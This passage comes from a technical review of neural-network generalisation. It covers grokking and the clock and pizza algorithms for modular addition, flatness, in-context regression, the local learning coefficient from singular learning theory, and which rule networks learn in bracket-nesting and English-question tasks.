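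In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights. In their account, training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only within a middle range of weight sizes. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data immediately but generalise only much later, once weight decay has shrunk the weights into that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible, since large initial weights are one way to make the general solution slower to reach. The next section covers another account, based on free energy.

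Grokking also occurs in much simpler models, including linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no competing circuits (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). A late jump in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a network has replaced memorised answers with an algorithm. For modular addition, the evidence of that change comes from the network's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still relies on Nanda's and Varma's explanations of grokking.

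### Clocks and pizzas

Training can also select among general algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call Nanda's algorithm the *clock*. They found that very similar networks often use the *pizza* algorithm instead, which starts with the same circle but finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on it rather than adding their angles.

On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8 from the centre, and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to. The area closest to each line is shaped like two opposite slices of pizza.

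This method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the answers are 10 and 0. Even with an odd modulus, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, the method is unreliable for pairs that are nearly so. The formula for the scores reflects this weakness:

$$\text{clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c))\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

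The extra factor is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they are opposite on a circle. In one network with a modulus of 59, Zhong and colleagues isolated each of three circles in turn, and the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left and 91.4% with all three. Accuracy is higher with three because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

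The architecture strongly affects which algorithm a network learns. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with *attention*, a mechanism that mixes information from different inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix between normal attention and a version with fixed proportions. Networks learned the pizza when attention was mostly fixed and the clock when it was mostly normal. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to learn the clock.

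All the networks in this comparison had perfect held-out accuracy, so their answers alone couldn't show which algorithm they used. Networks can also learn algorithms other than the clock and the pizza. Among one-layer networks with perfect accuracy, only 34% passed a strict test for placing the numbers on circles, and with two to four layers the share was 6–12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms unexplained.

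In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which identifies a number from its remainders, each of which narrows the options. For example, 4 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4.

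A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, the network uses an approximate version instead. Each hidden unit responds to a group of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and the correct answer is the one that fits the groups from every frequency. They found this pattern in both clocks and pizzas, and in networks with one to four layers.

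Few frequencies are needed. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other answer. For a modulus 100 times as large, eight frequencies give the same chance of a wider lead.

Whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms therefore depends on the level of detail. They narrow down the answer in the same general way but combine the inputs differently, which matters for predicting what a damaged network will get wrong.

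### Flatness during grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data before it generalises, so grokking can be used to test whether solutions that generalise are flat. Two studies from 2025 seem to have opposite results.

Fan and colleagues applied their basin-volume method to a network with one hidden layer, trained on about a third of the addition table modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the training data, held-out accuracy rose sharply while the training loss hardly changed. The basin shrank steadily, both during this rise and while held-out accuracy was flat. By this measure, the network moved from a flat solution that memorised the training data to a sharp one that generalised.

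In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on half of a table and measured its *relative flatness*, which is lower for flatter solutions. The value stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply around the time generalisation began.

The different definitions can explain much of the disagreement. Basin volume depends on all the network's weights, whereas relative flatness depends on only one layer, here the last, and is the curvature of the loss for that layer multiplied by the size of its weights. A network can become less sensitive to changes in its last layer while becoming more sensitive to changes elsewhere.

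Like adaptive sharpness, relative flatness depends on how confident the network is. In the simplest case with two classes, its value for a training example is s²p(1 − p), where s is the gap between the two scores and p is the probability given to the correct class. If p is 0.9, the gap is 2.2 and the value is 0.43. Multiplying the final weights by about 3.1 raises p to 0.999 and lowers the value to 0.05, so the network counts as nine times flatter although it still predicts the same classes. On Varma's account, an efficient circuit can produce larger gaps with the same total weight, so relative flatness could improve at the switch simply because the network becomes more confident.

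Han and colleagues penalised flatness to try to show that it causes generalisation. An image network trained on CIFAR-10 with this penalty reached about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% without it. When they removed the penalty partway through training and added standard regularisation, accuracy recovered and the sharpness value fell from 2,210 to 1.9. This is better evidence than timing alone, but it doesn't establish that flatness is necessary for generalisation. An accuracy of 60% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the sharp network had generalised considerably. The penalty also works only while the network is uncertain, so it may have lowered accuracy by preventing confident answers.

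The definitions may not explain everything, because the two studies also used different networks and amounts of data. Measuring both quantities during the same run would test this more directly. Fan's result shows that a network can generalise better as its basin shrinks. The rotation algorithm's short mathematical description doesn't mean that its weights can tolerate large errors.

### New sums from the same table

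These experiments test in-distribution generalisation, because the training sums and the held-out sums come from a random split of the same table. When a network trains on 30% of the table for modulus 113, each number appears as the first input in about 34 training sums, which together help determine its place on the circle.

The network would have no learned representation of a number that never appeared in training, even if it added all the other numbers perfectly. Modular addition therefore shows how data, weight decay and architecture can affect which algorithm a network learns, but not how the network would behave if its inputs came from a different source.

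## Transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt

Researchers can use linear regression to test a network on whole problems that were missing from its training data. A transformer can read a few worked examples of a regression problem in its *prompt* (its input) and predict the next answer without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*, and it is also how a language model picks up a task from a few examples. Researchers can limit the problems a transformer sees in training to find out whether it learns a general method or only those problems.

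### Two ways to use the examples

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) defines a *task* as a list w of eight numbers. Each prompt has up to 16 pairs (x, y) from a single task. The input x is a list of eight random numbers, and y is w·x (the sum of the products of their matching entries) plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs, without being given w.

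Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution. Every training prompt used one of these tasks with new inputs and new noise, so the transformer could memorise the tasks but never saw the same prompt twice.

One way to estimate w is a *Bayesian average* over the M training tasks, which gives more weight to the tasks that fit the earlier pairs:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

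The weights pᵢ add up to 1. The alternative is *ridge regression*, which makes no use of the list of training tasks:

$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here the rows of X are the earlier inputs, y is the list of their answers and I is the identity matrix. The Bayesian average has the lowest possible average error on prompts from the M training tasks, and ridge regression has the lowest on tasks from the whole normal distribution.

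Suppose that each task is a single number and the training tasks are 1 and 3. After one example with input 1 and output 3, the Bayesian average is 2.999, because task 1 would be very unlikely to produce that output. Ridge regression gives 3/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4. If the task is 3, the Bayesian average is much closer. Now suppose that the task is 2.4, which wasn't in the training data, and the prompt contains ten examples, each with input 1 and output 2.4. Ridge regression gives 24/10.25, or about 2.34, but the Bayesian average is 3.00, and further examples won't move it closer to 2.4.

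### How many tasks are enough

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched that of the Bayesian average. The transformer did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its error on new tasks approached that of ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of prompts per task. When there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, this made the transformer specialise in them. From 32,768 tasks upwards, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, although the Bayesian average would have given a lower training loss. They call the number of tasks at which the effect reverses the *task diversity threshold*.

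The transformer might have specialised if it had been trained for longer. But when the researchers trained a smaller transformer, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for four times as long, the threshold stayed where it was. The transformer might also have memorised the tasks imprecisely. To test this, they replaced each task in the Bayesian average with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still had a lower error than this blurred average.

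Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy, while more layers raised the threshold for the smaller transformer. The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 numbers to about 65,000 for 32. This is slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks, which is exponential in the length of w.

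The new tasks are out-of-distribution only in the sense that they aren't on the training list. They come from the same normal distribution as the training tasks.

### A general solution that disappears

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers come to learn one solution or the other during training. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, without weight decay. By the end, those trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the Bayesian average, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. This threshold is far below the earlier one, but the two experiments used different architectures and amounts of noise.

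With 16 to 128 tasks, the transformers first approximated ridge regression and later lost this ability. Their error on new tasks fell, then rose as they specialised. It was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. Panwar and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in 2024, and Raventós and colleagues saw it below the threshold in their smaller transformer. Doubling the number of tasks delayed the point at which that transformer came closest to ridge regression by about 39%.

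Specialising improves predictions on the training tasks. A developer who measured error only on new prompts from those tasks would therefore see it fall while the transformer was losing its ability to solve other tasks.

In grokking, the order is reversed, with the network memorising before it generalises, and both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly. In regression, the Bayesian average has a lower loss on the training distribution, so it isn't surprising that training ends there, but it is puzzling that a less accurate solution appears first.

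### Redundant weights and the learning coefficient

Carroll and colleagues look for an answer in *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant weights. Classical statistics usually assumes that different weights give different functions and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. Neural networks break both assumptions. For example, the two-weight network in the section on flat minima computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1).

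The theory measures this redundancy by volume. Take a small ball around a solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in it whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), and m is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears. A higher LLC means the volume shrinks faster, so the solution requires more precise weights.

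| Loss | Weights with a loss below ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w² | An interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | An interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of area πε | 1 |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² | A strip around a curve, with a width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

If the loss of a model with d weights curves upwards in every direction, the LLC is d/2, so twice the LLC acts as a count of the weights that matter. In the last row this count is one because the loss depends only on the product of the two weights.

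The LLC in that row is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second point is 50 times as sharp. Rescaling the weights can't change the LLC, so Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness doesn't apply to it. The LLC also distinguishes some losses that have the same curvature. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that counting the flat directions of the Hessian doesn't distinguish a loss of w⁴ from a loss that doesn't depend on w. The LLC is 1/4 for the first and 0 for the second.

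### Free energy

The LLC matters most directly in *Bayesian learning*. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It starts with a probability distribution over all settings and updates it after each example. The *free energy* of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of the probability it ends up with, apart from a constant that is the same for every region. Regions with lower free energy are therefore more probable. After n examples, the free energy around a solution is approximately

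$$F\approx n\times\text{loss}+\lambda\log n$$

The first term arises because the update multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−n × loss), where the loss is the average negative log probability of the correct answers. After n examples, only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the region's minimum still have much probability. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), which gives the second term. This approximation omits smaller terms in the full formula.

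Suppose solution A has an excess loss of 0.001 and an LLC of 50, while solution B has no excess loss and an LLC of 100.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 471 | 921 |
| 600,000 | 1,265 | 1,330 |
| 700,000 | 1,373 | 1,346 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,691 | 1,382 |

The learner gives the simpler solution, A, a higher probability than the more accurate one, B, until n reaches about 670,000, after which B has the higher probability. The change is abrupt because a difference of d in free energy means odds of e^d to 1. At 600,000 examples the odds are about 10²⁸ to 1 in favour of A, and at 700,000 they are more than 10¹¹ to 1 in favour of B.

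In Carroll's explanation, ridge regression is A and the Bayesian average over training tasks is B. With very few tasks, the Bayesian average should have both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so training goes straight to it. As the number of tasks grows, its LLC rises above that of ridge regression and its advantage in loss shrinks. Training then reaches ridge regression first and stays there longer. In the numerical example, reducing the excess loss of A from 0.001 to 0.0001 delays the switch from about 670,000 examples to about 7.9 million.

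### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Nobody can compute the volume V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead use a method that Lau and colleagues introduced, which explores the weights around a trained solution:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Take a small step that combines the downhill gradient on a batch of data, a weak pull back towards the trained weights and some random noise.
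3. Repeat this thousands of times and record the loss at each step.
4. Subtract the loss at the trained weights from the average recorded loss, and multiply the result by a constant t.

The constant t also sets how strongly the loss counteracts the sampler's noise. Carroll and colleagues used t = 30 and ran the sampler eight times for 4,000 steps each, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each run.

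For a loss of aw², the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2t), whatever the value of a. On a steeper curve, a movement of a given size raises the loss more, but the movements are smaller, and the two effects cancel. With t = 30, the rise is about 0.017, which gives the correct LLC of 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the rise is 1/(4t), which gives an LLC of 1/4.

This calculation leaves out the pull towards the starting point. With a pull of strength γ, a direction with curvature a adds ½ × ta/(ta + γ) to the estimate instead of ½. For Carroll's values of t = 30 and γ = 0.01, a direction with curvature of about 0.0003 adds only half of what it should. A stronger pull makes the estimate miss more directions, but a weaker one may let the sampler move to a different solution.

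Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, examines two further problems. If the weights aren't at a minimum, the sampler may reach a lower loss than the one it started from. The standard estimate is therefore negative on a straight slope. Using the variance of the recorded losses instead of their average avoids this, because the variance doesn't depend on the starting loss. But if each loss is computed on a small random batch, differences between batches also increase the variance.

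Cai estimated this batch noise by measuring the loss several times at the same weights. In five small networks trained on MNIST, the noise made up 77.5% of the variance after 40 passes through the data. The uncorrected variance fell in all five networks between passes 40 and 100. With the noise subtracted, the variance in each network dipped in the middle of training and then rose, so uncorrected measurements could give the wrong direction of change.

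### Testing the explanation

The estimates for Carroll's transformers partly support the free-energy explanation. The LLC of the networks that memorised their tasks rose with the number of tasks, and it exceeded the LLC of ridge regression from around the point where transformers began to learn ridge regression temporarily. The gap in loss between the two solutions also shrank, as expected. But the LLC of the memorising networks unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because these networks only partly approximated the Bayesian average.

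The sampler had not fully converged in some cases. One standard test suggested that most runs were far from convergence, but Carroll and colleagues discounted this result because the estimates drifted by less than 2% within a run for 22 of the 25 checkpoints they examined. The cases that visibly had not converged were final networks trained on few tasks, the ones that represent the memorising solution.

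A larger difficulty is that the formula describes Bayesian learning, whereas these networks learned by gradient descent. The explanation treats more training steps as more examples, which is only an analogy. It also predicts that the networks will eventually switch from ridge regression to the Bayesian average, because the average has a slightly lower loss for any finite number of tasks. Above the threshold, the transformers never made this switch.

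Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations for this. The network may be too small to memorise so many tasks, training may be too short, or the weights may lose their ability to change late in training. Gradient descent may also follow different rules. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which fits the first explanation, but the paper does not establish which is correct.

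The transformers trained on very few tasks also show that a low LLC doesn't guarantee good performance on new tasks. Their solution had a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression but failed on new tasks. The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set to do well on the training distribution, and storing a few tasks can require less precision than implementing a general method.

### Stages of training

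Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training for two small transformers, one trained on ordinary text and the other on regression with an unlimited supply of tasks. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, then looked for changes in each network's behaviour and internal structure.

| Network | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next word or word fragment from the current one |
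| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms the first half of a circuit for continuing repeated text |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Completes that circuit and begins to learn from context |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts roughly zero for every input |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples in the prompt |
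| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Improves on typical inputs and gets worse on unusually large ones |

Each network also had a final stage with no clear change, so the researchers could match most, but not all, boundaries in the LLC curve to a change in the network. They didn't need to know the final algorithm in advance, whereas Nanda and colleagues did for their progress measures for modular addition. In the regression network, measures based on the Hessian didn't show clear boundaries. But the match between LLC boundaries and changes is a correlation in two small networks, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that other transformers go through the same stages.

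Cai's concern about weights that aren't at a minimum applies here, because most of these measurements come from the middle of training. Hoogland and colleagues report that the estimates were stable as long as the pull towards the starting weights was strong enough.

The LLC fell during the third language stage and two late regression stages. In those regression stages, the network became simpler by this measure but got worse on large, unfamiliar inputs. Many weights in the final layer normalisation went to zero, and the network came to compute its prediction from a handful of internal dimensions. Its output then no longer depended on many of its other weights, which may explain part of the fall in the LLC.

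The LLC rises in the switch between A and B, so a falling LLC also needs a different explanation. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has lower free energy at any number of examples. This doesn't explain why training reaches the more complex solution first, and Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theory of these stages as an open problem.

### The free-energy account of grokking

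*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to grokking. The training set is fixed, so n doesn't grow during training. The memorising and general solutions both have almost no training loss, so their free energies differ mainly in the term λ log n. With 2,000 training sums, an LLC lower by 50 reduces the free energy by 380, which corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁶⁵ to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower LLC.

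They tested this on addition modulo 53, using a two-layer network whose 1,024 hidden units square their inputs. The LLC, averaged over 100 seeds, peaked before the jump in held-out accuracy and then declined, while training accuracy hardly changed. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone, yet its curve closely followed the loss on held-out sums. The trace of the Hessian followed the LLC until the end of grokking. After that, the trace rose while the LLC kept falling, so the solution was becoming both sharper and simpler.

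Cullen and colleagues also derive a formula for the LLC of each solution. The general solution was expected to have the lower LLC, but for this network its formula gives 80,896, while the formula for the memorising solution gives at most 27,136. The memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, so the two formulas don't count the same weights. The figure for the general solution is also a reference value, and the trained network may have a lower LLC if many of its hidden units are redundant. The evidence that grokking leads to a lower LLC therefore comes from the measured curves and depends on the accuracy of the sampler.

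The account also doesn't explain the delay, because free energy ranks the two solutions but doesn't determine how long gradient descent takes to get from one to the other. Cullen and colleagues treat the delay as a separate question about the optimiser. Varma's account addresses it by proposing that the network learns the general circuit more slowly than it memorises.

### From the LLC to error on new data

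For a Bayesian learner, the average loss on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy when that example arrives. The free energy's λ log n term, where λ is the LLC, grows by about λ/n per example. After 10,000 examples, a solution with an LLC of 50 therefore has an extra loss of about 0.005, and one with an LLC of 100 has about 0.01.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026) write in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that, for networks trained by gradient descent, the link was only empirical until recently. They prove two results that don't assume Bayesian learning. The first is that the number of directions in which the true risk curves upwards at a minimum is at most twice the LLC.

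The second concerns the *covering number*, the smallest number of balls of a given radius τ needed to cover all the loss functions that nearby weights produce. A smaller covering number gives a tighter limit on the gap between training error and true risk. Around the best possible weights, Muta and Imaizumi show that it is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{C}{\tau-\rho}\right)^{2\lambda}$$

where C and ρ are constants and τ must be larger than ρ. If the expression in brackets is 2, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ for an LLC of 50 and 2²⁰⁰ for an LLC of 100. The number of weights doesn't appear explicitly, unlike in most older bounds.

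The result requires that the loss be an analytic function of the weights, a strong form of smoothness that networks with ReLUs lack, and that some setting of the weights achieve the lowest risk any function could. The proof doesn't show that training ends near such weights. Both theorems define risk as the average loss over a single data distribution, so they don't bound a transformer's error when its tasks come from a different one.

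## Balanced brackets: one training set, two rules

Researchers can test which solution training selects by building a training set that two known rules fit perfectly, then giving the trained networks inputs where the rules disagree. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with strings of brackets in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They also tried to use each network's internal activity on ordinary inputs to predict which rule it would follow.

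### The two rules

Each network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and accepts or rejects it. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The *counting rule* accepts the string if the totals are equal:

$$o(n)=c(n)$$

The *nesting rule* also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket as its partner:

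$$o(j)\ge c(j)\quad\text{for every } j$$

The difference o(j) − c(j) is the *depth* at position j. Both rules require the depth to end at zero, but only the nesting rule forbids it from falling below zero at any position.

| String | Depth after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Training |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Reject | Reject | Training |
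| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | OOD test |

The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so the two rules gave the same label to every training string. The OOD test had 1,000 strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A network accepts all of these strings if it follows the counting rule and none if it follows the nesting rule.

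Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers. Each layer had two or four *attention heads*, which are separate attention mechanisms that work in parallel. They used three strengths of weight decay, including zero, and trained each combination of settings 15 times, pairing each of five sets of initial weights with each of three data orders. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind as the training strings.

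### What the networks learned

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every OOD string | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied most. The number of heads made no significant difference.

Li and colleagues grouped the networks by how similar their OOD answers were. One cluster followed the counting rule and another roughly followed the nesting rule. The researchers take this as evidence that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. But only three of the 270 networks rejected every OOD string, and only 53% settled during training at a rejection rate of either at most 20% or at least 80%.

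A high rejection rate also doesn't prove that a network checks the nesting. Suppose a network checks only that a string has equal totals, starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one. It would still reject 81% of the 20-bracket strings that have equal totals but improper nesting.

A third cluster contained 18 one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay. They accepted OOD strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. This heuristic would be right on only about 75% of training strings, so the networks must have handled those strings differently. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a leftover circuit that was useful early in training, which the network later learned to override only on familiar strings. In support of this, many one-layer networks that ended with the counting rule seemed to use the heuristic earlier in training, and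 no network trained with weight decay still used it at the end.

A single rule, "accept if the totals are equal and the first bracket is an opening one", would also produce the same answers, and it fits all the training data. The final answers therefore don't show whether the networks use this rule or have a leftover circuit.

Li and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in their initial weights, or only in the order of their training data. Either change often moved the OOD rejection rate by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. Large pretrained classifiers, which the next section covers, also vary with the random seed.

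### Why depth matters

A transformer can check nesting with two layers. In the first, each position averages the brackets up to that point, counting an opening bracket as 1 and a closing bracket as −1. For "))((", the averages are −1, −1, −1/3 and 0. An average is negative exactly where the depth is negative, so the second layer can reject the string if any average is negative.

These networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket. In a one-layer network, the computation at the marker can use the individual brackets but not averages computed at earlier positions. This makes it easy to compare the total numbers of opening and closing brackets, but much harder to check the depth at every position. This is only a sketch of how a network could apply the depth rule, but it fits the finding that one-layer networks never learned it.

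LSTMs, an older kind of network, read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal memory, which makes running depth a natural quantity for them to store. Every LSTM that Li and colleagues trained rejected more than 60% of the OOD strings.

### Which rule is simplest?

The counting rule has the shorter description, since it is the nesting rule with one condition removed. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting, so regularisation does not always favour the shortest description. With the strongest weight decay, all 30 two-layer networks ended up on the nesting side.

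Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the training settings, much as the simplicity bias of random networks depends on their architecture. The effect of weight decay here depends on the number of layers, whereas in modular addition it depended on the amount of data.

Training could still favour whichever rule needs smaller weights in a given architecture, as Varma and colleagues proposed for grokking. Researchers could test this by training networks of each depth on data that fit only one rule and measuring how large their weights are. Without that measurement, the claim that training prefers the simpler rule doesn't predict which rule a two-layer or three-layer network will learn.

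### Predicting the rule from attention

To predict OOD behaviour without using OOD inputs, Li and colleagues looked at how strongly the final marker attended to each bracket in familiar strings. They call a position a *violation* if the depth there is below zero. Many rejected training strings contain violations, so researchers can see how a network responds to violations before any OOD test.

A head *tracks violations* in a string if some threshold separates the attention it gives to violations from the attention it gives to all other positions. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it does this for at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. There are two main types:

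- A *violation-detecting* head gives more attention to the violations.
- A *sign-matching* head gives more attention to violations if the string ends below zero, and to the other positions if it doesn't.

Hierarchical heads never appeared in the first layer, which fits the two-step account above. Among two-layer and three-layer networks with at least one hierarchical head, 96% rejected more than half of the OOD strings. The method found no hierarchical head in 32% of the networks that rejected more than half, perhaps because a network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

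Two-layer networks tend towards nesting anyway, which makes the 96% less impressive. Li and colleagues therefore compared the method with predictions from the training settings alone. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen network from the nesting cluster above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Unseen networks, random split | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
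|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If other networks with the same settings are available, their behaviour predicts a network's behaviour better than its attention does. For a new combination of settings, attention still predicts moderately well, while the settings alone are almost useless. The second column is the more demanding test, but only six combinations contained both kinds of network, with 30 networks in each.

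The search for hierarchical heads also started from two known candidate rules. The predictor based on general statistics didn't use the definition of nesting, but fitting it required networks whose out-of-distribution behaviour was already known. A developer with one large model and no list of candidate rules would have neither advantage.

### Heads that work against the rule

A head that predicts the nesting rule might not help the network apply it. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced all of a network's attention patterns with uniform attention, which gives every available position the same weight, and measured the OOD rejection rate again.

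The rate fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help to enforce nesting. But it rose in networks with sign-matching heads, which means they followed the nesting rule more closely without the pattern that had predicted they would follow it. Changing one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

The definition of a sign-matching head suggests a reason. Every OOD string ends at depth zero, so the head attends to the positions that aren't violations. In "))((", only the last bracket qualifies, so the final marker gets little information from the three positions that show the string is badly nested. The head still depends on depth information, so its presence is a sign that the network has computed what the nesting rule requires. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are either a side effect of learning the rule or a mechanism that malfunctions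 on OOD strings.

This result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on OOD strings, where 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations instead. When they sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the attention patterns tended to lower the rejection rate for both types. The evidence that some heads suppress the rule is therefore weaker for the heads a researcher could identify before seeing any OOD strings.

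Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was weakly correlated with the effect on out-of-distribution strings (0.24). Testing only on familiar strings could therefore make a mechanism look unimportant even when the network relies on it for unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

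Networks that perform equally well can also develop specialised attention in different layers. In another bracket task, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a network trained from one extra seed reached similar accuracy with this attention in the first layer instead of the second.

### Forming English questions

The bracket experiment follows the design of an older one on English grammar. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, while a *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both give the right question here, but they disagree about "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

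- The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules but still learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate bias towards it. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, looked for such a bias in neural networks. During training, their networks formed questions only from sentences on which the rules agree. They also copied statements, including some that would distinguish the rules if turned into questions.

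Small design choices changed which rule a network followed. LSTMs almost always followed the linear rule. GRUs, a similar kind of recurrent network, chose the main-clause auxiliary in 78% of test sentences with one type of attention and 17% with another (medians over 100 runs). For one simpler design, this figure ranged from 17% to 90% when only the random seed changed.

A GRU keeps the values in its memory within fixed limits, while the values in an LSTM's memory can keep growing, which makes counting easier. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's memory in the same way, its median rose from 5% to 43%. Counting helps a network track word order, which may favour the linear rule. In the bracket task, counting helps it track depth, which may be why LSTMs leaned towards nesting there. The same architecture can therefore favour a linear rule in one task and a hierarchical rule in another.

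McCoy and colleagues checked for this kind of dependence with a second task, in which networks changed verbs from past to present tense. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims", which agrees with "zebra", and the linear rule gives "swim", which agrees with "yaks". All the networks that read words in sequence followed the linear rule. Only a network whose structure matched the correct grammatical tree of each sentence favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks, and it lost this preference when given incorrect trees.

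### Longer training and a different objective

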